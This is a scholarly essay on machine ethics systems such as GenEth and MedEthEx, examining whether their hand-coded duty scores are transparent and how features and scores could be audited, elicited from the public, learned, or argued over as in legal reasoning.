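Graff says that systems like GenEth leave people to do "most of the ethical work" by supplying the values of the duties. This isn't necessarily a defect, according to Graff, but it means that nobody should deploy such systems without direct oversight and makes it questionable whether they belong to machine ethics at all. Even a system that could find those values itself would probably encounter morally relevant features that fit none of its duties.

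Choosing broader features doesn't solve this. Graff imagines a healthcare robot deciding whether to tell a patient's family that he has refused his medicine. The designers might give it the feature "the family is appropriately concerned about his health". But appropriate concern can show in tone of voice, frequency of visits, and many other things, so deciding whether the family is appropriately concerned raises the same difficulty.

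Graff's argument does not favour neural networks either. They can extract features from raw data, but they may learn the wrong ones. A robot that learns to stop a patient from buying food with gluten might respond to anything shaped like bread, and then stop him from buying a new gluten-free loaf. A network therefore still uses an encoding, but it forms this encoding during training, and the result is harder to find than a list of duties.

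The Andersons mainly reply that their machines will work in particular domains, each with a limited number of relevant features. In the interview, Michael Anderson also says that people have the same problem, since their capabilities are finite too and they can only hope to learn from their mistakes. Graff anticipates this reply, arguing that people can point out to each other what they overlooked, and that the response shows whether the other person has understood. Adding a rule to a machine, Graff argues, repairs one specific fault but does not improve its general sensitivity. This somewhat understates what a new duty does in GenEth, since a duty to prevent harm to persons would affect every later case in which someone scores it. But it wouldn't help anyone notice the next missing duty.

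A related worry is that a machine might fail to recognise a situation as a moral one. Susan Leigh Anderson replies that it never has to, because the principle covers all its actions, however trivial. This is an advantage over a system that applies ethics only when something seems to be at stake. But even if the machine always consults its principle, its duties may not include what matters in a particular situation.

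Graff also allows for limited domains, provided people can list nearly all the features that could matter and state without exceptions how they matter. These conditions are most likely to hold in public roles where officials should ignore personal ties and use little discretion. Graff's example is disaster triage, since most countries already use formal procedures such as checklists to decide which casualties to treat first. But a public role isn't enough by itself. Between 2004 and 2019 the Dutch tax office falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, mostly because of innocent administrative errors. Some parliamentarians and journalists partly blamed checklists and algorithms that gave officials too little freedom to look at individual cases.

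By these standards, MedEthEx's dilemma is a poor candidate, because so much depends on what a worker knows about one patient. The Andersons nearly agree. In their 2014 test, the ethicists disagreed most about patients who refuse treatment, and the Andersons say a system is less likely to work autonomously in that domain because it is so ethically sensitive. They consider medication reminders better suited to autonomous work. Graff's example of the refused medicine and the family falls within the domain of medication reminders, so the two sides disagree about a machine that someone might build.

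The claim that ethicists agree on the relevant features also needs its own evidence, because agreement on verdicts doesn't establish it. The physicians in the study by Chandak and colleagues often disagreed about whether an option affected a principle at all, which gives some reason to doubt the claim. If ethicists did agree, premise 2 would lose much of its force, because hardly anyone would dispute the encoding. The judgment would still be missing from the rule, but that would matter less, just as it matters little that a speed limit doesn't define "car".

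### Law, advice and Ross

Every general rule needs someone to decide what falls under it. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gives the example of a ban on vehicles in a park, which leaves open whether it covers bicycles or roller skates. Nobody concludes from this that the ban is useless or that written law is no more transparent than a ruler's whims. If the objection counted against every rule that needs interpretation, we would have to reject written law too.

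This reply defeats the complaint that someone had to make a judgment, but it is weaker against the complaint that nobody can see that judgment. A court that classes a bicycle as a vehicle usually gives its reasons, so a later court can distinguish a child's tricycle by showing that those reasons don't apply. A later scorer who sees only a +2 has no reasons to examine. The comparison with law therefore supports having explicit rules, but not using bare numbers to record how they were applied.

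*Why machines cannot be moral* (Sparrow, 2021) suggests that people may most need help with the step before the rule. Sparrow imagines Adam, who must decide whether doctors should make further efforts to save his father and follows the recommendation of an ethics app. Relying on an app to calculate compound interest would be fine, because anyone's answer to a mathematical problem will do, but a moral dilemma belongs to the person who faces it. Good moral advice therefore more often offers a new way of "framing" the dilemma, and seldom adds new facts.

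If that is right, MedEthEx's clauses apply only after the most useful thinking is done. But its questions also help frame the case. A nurse who has been treating a refusal as stubbornness may start to wonder about pain or family pressure when answering questions about them. Sparrow accepts that the value of advice drawn from ethical theory doesn't depend on who gives it, though the best advice comes from someone who has faced a similar dilemma. A worker could reasonably find MedEthEx's questions more helpful than its answers.

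The Andersons can also appeal to Ross, who left the whole weighing of duties to judgment in the particular case. A system that leaves only the scoring to judgment is more explicit than the theory it comes from, so someone who accepts Ross's theory has little reason to object that some judgment remains.

Ross's judgment, however, comes last, after a person has considered the act in all its aspects, while a worker using MedEthEx judges one duty at a time before the principle combines the scores. Scoring duties separately can protect against bias, because a worker who scores autonomy on its own is less free to call a refusal irrational merely because its consequences are terrible. But the procedure has no step for revisiting the scores when the combined result looks wrong. A robot that acts on MedEthEx's principle can't reject a bad result the way a worker can ignore bad advice.

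### Understandable inputs

Researchers in interpretable machine learning call the property in dispute decomposability. It is one of several senses of transparency that Zachary Lipton distinguishes in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016). A model is simulatable if a person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time, and decomposable if every part of it, including each input, has an intuitive explanation. The requirement on inputs rules out some otherwise simple models because their features are anonymous or heavily engineered.

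MedEthEx has four short clauses, so it is about as simulatable as a model can be. Whether it is decomposable depends on the levels. Each level belongs to a duty with a familiar name and a published definition, so the levels aren't anonymous. But they are certainly engineered, because a person has reduced a bedside conversation to a whole number.

Lipton warns that even the parts of a simple model can mislead. In a model that predicts flu, vaccination might appear to raise or lower the risk, depending on whether the other features include old age or a weak immune system. MedEthEx's clauses have a similar weakness, because the importance they appear to give harm depends partly on how someone classified the cancer patient's death.

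Lipton also notes that neural networks often work on raw or lightly processed inputs, whereas simple models may need heavily engineered features to perform as well. Delphi illustrates this trade-off. *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022) reports that Delphi called killing a bear wrong, but okay if it was to save your child and bad if it was to please your child. Anyone can understand these sentences, change a phrase and see whether the verdict changes, but not why. With MedEthEx, the reasoning from the levels is easy to follow, but the wording that led to the levels may be gone.

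Delphi's inputs are also incomplete. Talat and colleagues object that it receives situations in a stripped-down form, and that it may be impossible to determine in advance which context a moral decision requires. A user who types a sentence about a bear has already decided what to leave out. The problem of relevant descriptions thus affects both kinds of system, but MedEthEx loses further detail when it turns the description into levels.

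### What a reviewer can learn from "autonomy +2"

Suppose a man refused an antibiotic and died, and a hospital reviewer finds only MedEthEx's numbers for his case. The numbers are the same as the religious patient's, including the +2 on autonomy for accepting the refusal, so the program advised accepting it.

The reviewer can tell from the +2 that the worker believed the man met all three criteria for a fully autonomous decision. A +1 would have been less informative, because it wouldn't show which criterion he failed. The reviewer can also tell that the autonomy score decided the program's advice. With a +1, the program would have advised another conversation, but no change to the harm or benefit scores could have changed the advice.

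So the reviewer knows what to investigate. If the man's letters show that he thought he had a cold, the +2 was wrong, and so was the advice based on it. A neural network that had read the notes and printed "accept" would not have given the reviewer such a definite claim to check. The Andersons' case for named duties and small numbers is strongest here.

The score doesn't show what the man said, how long the worker spent with him, whether the worker hesitated, or how much understanding counted as enough. Without a record of the conversation, the reviewer can't tell whether the judgment was careful.

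The scoring may even hide part of the weighing that the principle is supposed to make explicit. Buchanan and Brock, whose book supplied some of MedEthEx's training verdicts, defend a standard of competence that rises with the risk of the patient's choice. A patient may understand enough to refuse a mild painkiller but not enough to refuse a drug that would save his life. Some workers might score autonomy the same way, giving a certain degree of understanding +2 when little is at stake but only +1 when the patient could die. Others might use the same standard whatever the risk.

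Under the first clause, the worker should accept a fully autonomous refusal whatever the harm. If the worker used the rising standard, the harm already affected what counted as fully autonomous. The reviewer would then be wrong to conclude that the danger to the man's life played no part in the advice, even though the clause that decided his case doesn't mention harm.

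## Ways to open the features and scores to challenge

A reviewer who finds only "autonomy +2" needs a way to examine the judgment behind that score. Several methods from machine ethics, the social sciences, medical image recognition and law could help.

### Explanation by argument

Liao and colleagues build their explanations for the eldercare robot with assumption-based argumentation. In this kind of logic, each argument rests on assumptions, and one argument attacks another by proving the opposite of one of its assumptions. An argument survives if nothing attacks it, or if other surviving arguments defeat its attackers.

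For the robot, the assumptions are that particular duty vectors are acceptable. If the vector for warning the patient is acceptable, the robot should warn her. Other rules combine one action's vector with a clause of the learned principle to reject a rival's vector. When the patient has refused her medicine, this produces ten arguments. Four support an action, and six reject a rival. (Reminding her and engaging her get no supporting argument, because neither satisfies any duty.)

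Nothing attacks the vector for warning the patient, so the robot warns her. The argument for charging the battery fails because warning is preferable under clause 7. Preventing some harm to the patient outweighs keeping the robot ready, even if that somewhat reduces her autonomy. Both actions score -1 on good to the patient, so the explanation leaves that duty out.

This is a good answer to someone who asks why the robot didn't go and charge itself. But "acceptable" here means only that no rival action's vector outranks this one's. Suppose the patient's daughter objects that a warning will prevent no harm, because her mother has ignored every earlier warning. She is disputing the warning's score of 1 on harm, but no rule in the system has a score as its conclusion, so her objection can't defeat anything.

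She could dispute a perception, such as a battery reading. Under the rules that Liao and colleagues propose for conflicting battery readings, a low reading defeats a full one, but a full reading defeats a low one only if the battery is normal. In their example the sensors also report an abnormal battery, so the robot concludes that the battery is low. The decision tree then produces new levels, and charging scores 2 on readiness instead of 1, although the robot still warns the patient. So challenging a perception can change a level, but only through the decision tree, which is not itself open to challenge.

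The same logic could also apply to the levels. A designer could treat each level as an assumption and add rules that defeat it, for instance that a warning prevents no harm if the patient has ignored the last three. The daughter's objection would then count. But someone would have to write such rules for every level that people might dispute, and the tree can produce thousands of levels.

### Auditing a score as a measurement

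Social scientists often have to measure things they can't observe directly, such as socioeconomic status. They call such a thing a construct, and the procedure for measuring it an operationalization. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) argue in *Measurement and Fairness* that many unfair computer systems result from a mismatch between the two. In one of their examples, American hospitals used a program to select patients for extra care. The program was meant to find the patients with the greatest needs, but it predicted patients' future costs instead. Black patients had less access to care, so they had cost less than white patients with similar needs, and they made up only 18% of those selected.

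Autonomy is a construct, and MedEthEx's levels are an operationalization of it. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven aspects of construct validity, the extent to which a measurement captures what it is supposed to. Here is what an auditor might ask under each:

| Aspect | Question about the autonomy level |
|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the levels look plausible, or has someone entered +2 for a delirious patient? |
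| Content validity | Do the three criteria cover everything that belongs to autonomy, and nothing else? |
| Convergent validity | Do the levels broadly agree with an established test of decisional capacity? |
| Discriminant validity | Do the levels follow something they shouldn't, such as the patient's accent? |
| Predictive validity | Do patients scored +1 change their minds more often in the following week than those scored +2? |
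| Hypothesis validity | Do the levels support what clinicians already believe, for example that a clear explanation makes a choice more autonomous? |
| Consequential validity | Does using the levels do damage, for example because workers enter +2 to avoid a difficult conversation? |

An auditor could test some of these questions with simple experiments. For example, the auditor could give two groups of scorers the same record of a conversation, but tell one group that the patient refused a mild painkiller and the other that he refused a life-saving antibiotic. If the second group enters +1 more often, the danger to the patient is affecting his autonomy score.

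It may still be unclear whether that is a mistake. A hospital that follows Buchanan and Brock, who think the standard of competence should rise with the risk, would want the score to fall. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish disputes about how to measure something from disputes about what it is. The second kind concerns values, and stating these disputes mathematically can hide them from the people they affect. An audit can't settle which standard is right, but the hospital has to choose one before anybody can tell whether a score is correct.

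A written scoring guide could record that choice, with an example for each level and an instruction for doubtful patients, such as the recent convert. Several people could then score each case independently, before anyone has said which action is preferable, so that nobody adjusts a level to fit a verdict. Jacobs and Wallach leave agreement between raters out of their account because they consider it less relevant to quantitative methods. In MedEthEx, though, a person assigns the levels by judgment, and the physicians who tagged clinical dilemmas for Chandak and colleagues often disagreed.

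A guide can also make scorers agree without making them right. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on language models as judges, distinguishes random errors, which make repeated measurements inconsistent, from systematic errors, which bias them. Three scorers who follow the same bad guide may agree perfectly while making the same systematic errors.

Independent scoring takes time, so it helps to know which levels matter most. The earlier one-step test of the robot's levels raised only those for notifying the overseer, but an auditor could go through the whole table. Since clauses set only minimums, raising one of warning's levels or lowering a rival's can't hurt warning. That leaves 42 changes that might, namely lowering one of warning's seven levels or raising one of its rivals' 35. Checking the ten clauses by hand, on a scale from -2 to 2, shows that 16 of these changes stop warning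 from being preferable to every other action:

| Duty | Changes tested | Changes that matter |
|---|---:|---:|
| Immobility | 6 | 6 |
| Commitments | 6 | 2 |
| Harm | 6 | 2 |
| Good | 6 | 2 |
| Non-interaction | 6 | 2 |
| Autonomy | 6 | 2 |
| Readiness | 6 | 0 |

An auditor with little time could ignore readiness in this situation and start with immobility, even though all six actions score 0 on it. The test also flags the odd score for going back to look for a task, which is scored as doing the patient some good. If the tree had given this action a 2 instead of a 1, the principle would no longer have preferred warning her.

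The test finds the numbers a verdict depends on, whether or not they are wrong. It cannot test a duty that isn't on the list.

### Asking other people for the features

Ethicists may leave something out, so designers could ask a wider group what matters. The most sustained attempt to do this involves kidney exchanges, in which patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors. An algorithm looks for the largest possible set of transplants, but several sets are often equally large. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, used the public's moral judgments to break these ties.

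First, 100 people recruited online each named four attributes of patients that an allocation policy should consider and four that it should not. Two researchers independently sorted the answers into categories. The team dropped attributes that the existing system already used and kept categories with more supporters than opponents. It then chose the three most popular: age (80 for and 10 against), health-related behaviour (53 and 5) and general health (44 and 9). It left out having dependents, which came fourth with 18 for and 5 against.

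The team reduced each category to two values. Patients were 30 or 70 years old, had drunk once a month or five times a day before their diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. This gave eight possible patients, and another 289 people chose between them in all 28 possible pairs.

This gave the public a real say in the list, but the researchers still shaped it. Their instructions mentioned age as an example, which probably made people more likely to name it. People also had to think of the attributes themselves. Only nine of the 100 suggested criminal records, but Freedman and colleagues accept that perhaps 30 would have approved of considering them if asked directly. The researchers also used a question about alcohol to represent people's concerns about diet.

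The exact weights mattered much less. In simulations of five years of matching, patients with the most favoured profile got a match nearly twice as often as those with the least favoured one. When Freedman and colleagues replaced the estimated weights with nearly equal ones in the same order, the results hardly changed. That should reassure anyone worried about the spacing of a moral scale, but these weights only broke ties. The researchers refused to use them to trade one patient's life against two others', where the exact weights could matter more.

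Several of the same researchers later helped study how people use such features. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public. Most thought time on the waiting list mattered, but for different reasons. Some took it as a sign of urgent need, some as a measure of how long the patient had suffered on dialysis, and some thought that people should wait their turn. Similarly, a patient's past drinking could be used to predict how well he would look after a new kidney, or it could be held against him. These reasons lead to different scores. For example, a patient who has stopped drinking is likely to look after a kidney well but may still be blamed for having drunk.

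Half of the 20 people used thresholds or otherwise departed from a simple scale. Three cared only about whether a patient had any dependents. For them, the difference between no children and one is important, but the difference between one and two doesn't matter. A system that subtracts raw numbers gets 1 in both cases. A designer can fix this by scoring "none" as 0 and "any" as 1, but that scale would be wrong for someone who thinks each additional child matters.

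Four people changed their minds during the interview. Two of them changed their minds about dependents when the interviewer asked for their reasons. This is a reason to talk to people rather than collect their choices, because a list of choices wouldn't have shown that their reasons had changed.

People also change their answers without an interviewer. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, followed 404 people through three to five sessions of 60 kidney decisions each. This time the researchers chose the eight features, drawing on transplant practice and earlier studies. Six decisions came up repeatedly, and on average people answered the same decision differently about 6% to 20% of the time. Their answers were less stable when the decision involved more trade-offs between the patients.

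Some of these changes may come from reflection and others from tiredness. When two verdicts contradict each other, GenEth's users could first ask the ethicist again a week later, which is much easier than adding a duty.

Choosing better questions may not reveal a missing feature either. In active learning, a general version of GenEth's help function, a program picks the question likely to be most informative. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) tested this on simulated people, some of whom used different features from the learner's. When the learner's model was badly wrong, questions chosen this way worked about as well as random ones.

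### Learning the features

A program could instead learn some of the encoding, and the least ambitious way is to keep the features and learn only their scales. In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) fitted a separate curve to each feature for each person, using kidney allocation decisions by 15 people in one study and 40 in another. In one participant's curves, going from no dependents to one mattered far more than going from one to two, and extra years of life counted only for patients with no dependents.

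Their models predicted people's choices about as well as the best standard methods (90% in both studies, against 90% and 89% for logistic regression). The models' main advantage is that a person can look at a curve and say whether it matches what they meant. GenEth's users could check a level in the same way. But the researchers had still supplied the features.

In inductive logic programming, the learner can also introduce a term that nobody gave it because the term makes the rules simpler. This is called predicate invention. In the standard textbook example, a program has to learn what a grandparent is from facts about mothers and fathers. Without a word for "parent", it needs four rules, one for each combination of mother and father. If it invents a term that covers both, it needs only one rule about grandparents. The program might call this term "inv1", and a person has to recognise that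 it means "parent".

MedEthEx's learner would gain little from this, because it receives only numbers. If it received facts about each patient instead, it might learn that settled refusals belong together whether they are religious or secular. It could also group patients in a meaningless way that happens to fit the verdicts, a serious risk with only four training cases. Someone would still have to decide which facts to record.

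Concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues named in 2020, start from raw data such as images or text. People choose a list of concepts and label examples of each. A neural network learns to predict the concepts, and a second model predicts the final answer from those predictions alone. One of Koh and colleagues' systems graded arthritis in knee X-rays by first predicting features such as bone spurs. If a doctor sees that the network has missed a bone spur, she can correct that concept, and the grade changes. A hospital could build a similar system that reads a patient's notes, estimates harm, benefit and autonomy, and passes these estimates to MedEthEx's clauses.

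The main problem is leakage, in which a concept's score carries information that its name doesn't suggest. Suppose the hospital trains both stages together on past decisions, and its doctors challenged young patients' refusals more often than old patients'. The network gives a young man 0.91 for "fully autonomous" and an old man 0.98. A reader would take both scores as a yes, but the second stage may have learned to recommend accepting refusals only above 0.95. The young man's age would then have changed the advice, while the record shows only his autonomy score.

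Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated this kind of leakage in 2021 and found that the obvious remedies did not fully remove it. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini and colleagues (2025) proposed ways to measure it, and their measures strongly predicted how a model behaved when people corrected its concepts. Such a correction is a challenge to a score. If hidden differences in the decimals carry part of the answer, correcting a concept may not have the effect that the concept's name suggests.

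MedEthEx's crude levels have an advantage here, since a choice between +1 and +2 can hide little information. It can still hide some, because a worker who applies Buchanan and Brock's rising standard lets the harm affect the autonomy level.

### Arguing over whether a factor is present

Lawyers have long argued over how to describe the facts of a case. Bench-Capon (2019), in *Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems*, points out that legislators can't foresee every exception, so they often use vague terms such as "reasonable cause" and let courts decide what falls under them. Some programs that model legal reasoning therefore treat the step from facts to a legal description as open to argument.

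The best-known early example is HYPO, which the computer scientist and lawyer Kevin Ashley developed in the 1980s for disputes over trade secrets. Later programs in this tradition describe a case by its factors, which are typical patterns of fact that favour one side. For instance, having taken security measures helps the owner of a secret, while having told outsiders helps the other side. A program can cite an earlier case with similar factors, and the opponent can point to differences or cite a counterexample.

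Suppose a bakery sues a former employee for taking its recipe. The bakery kept the recipe in a locked cabinet, but the key hung on the wall beside it. Before anyone can weigh the factors, the two sides have to settle whether the bakery took security measures:

1. The bakery cites a case in which a court accepted a locked drawer as a security measure.
2. The employee replies that only the director had a key to that drawer, whereas anyone could open the bakery's cabinet.
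3. The bakery cites another case, in which a sign saying "staff only" was enough.

Whoever wins, the next owner of a badly locked cabinet can rely on the court's reasons or try to show that they don't apply.

A hospital could treat "fully autonomous" in the same way. A worker who wants to enter +2 for the recent convert would cite an earlier patient whose new beliefs the hospital respected. A colleague might reply that the earlier patient had lived by those beliefs for two years. If they recorded the exchange, a reviewer could see the reasoning behind the +2 and dispute a particular step. GenEth already keeps the cases behind each clause, but it would also need to keep the reasons for each level, and someone would need the authority to settle disputes.

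Arguing over features and scores takes a lot of time. A court can spend months on whether a factor applies, but a robot with a patient who won't take her pills has to act within minutes. Arguments about past scores could still improve the examples the robot's decision tree learns from.

Automation might reduce the work. Gray, Savelka, Oliver and Ashley (2024), in *Using LLMs to Discover Legal Factors*, had language models read court opinions and propose a list of factors with definitions. With a little human help, the factors predicted case outcomes moderately well, though not as well as expert-defined factors. Court opinions suit this method because judges write down why they describe a case as they do. But MedEthEx's training cases come with only a few sentences each, and a ward's records may contain nothing about why a worker thought a refusal was autonomous. To learn factors this way,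 a hospital would first have to ask its staff to write those reasons down.
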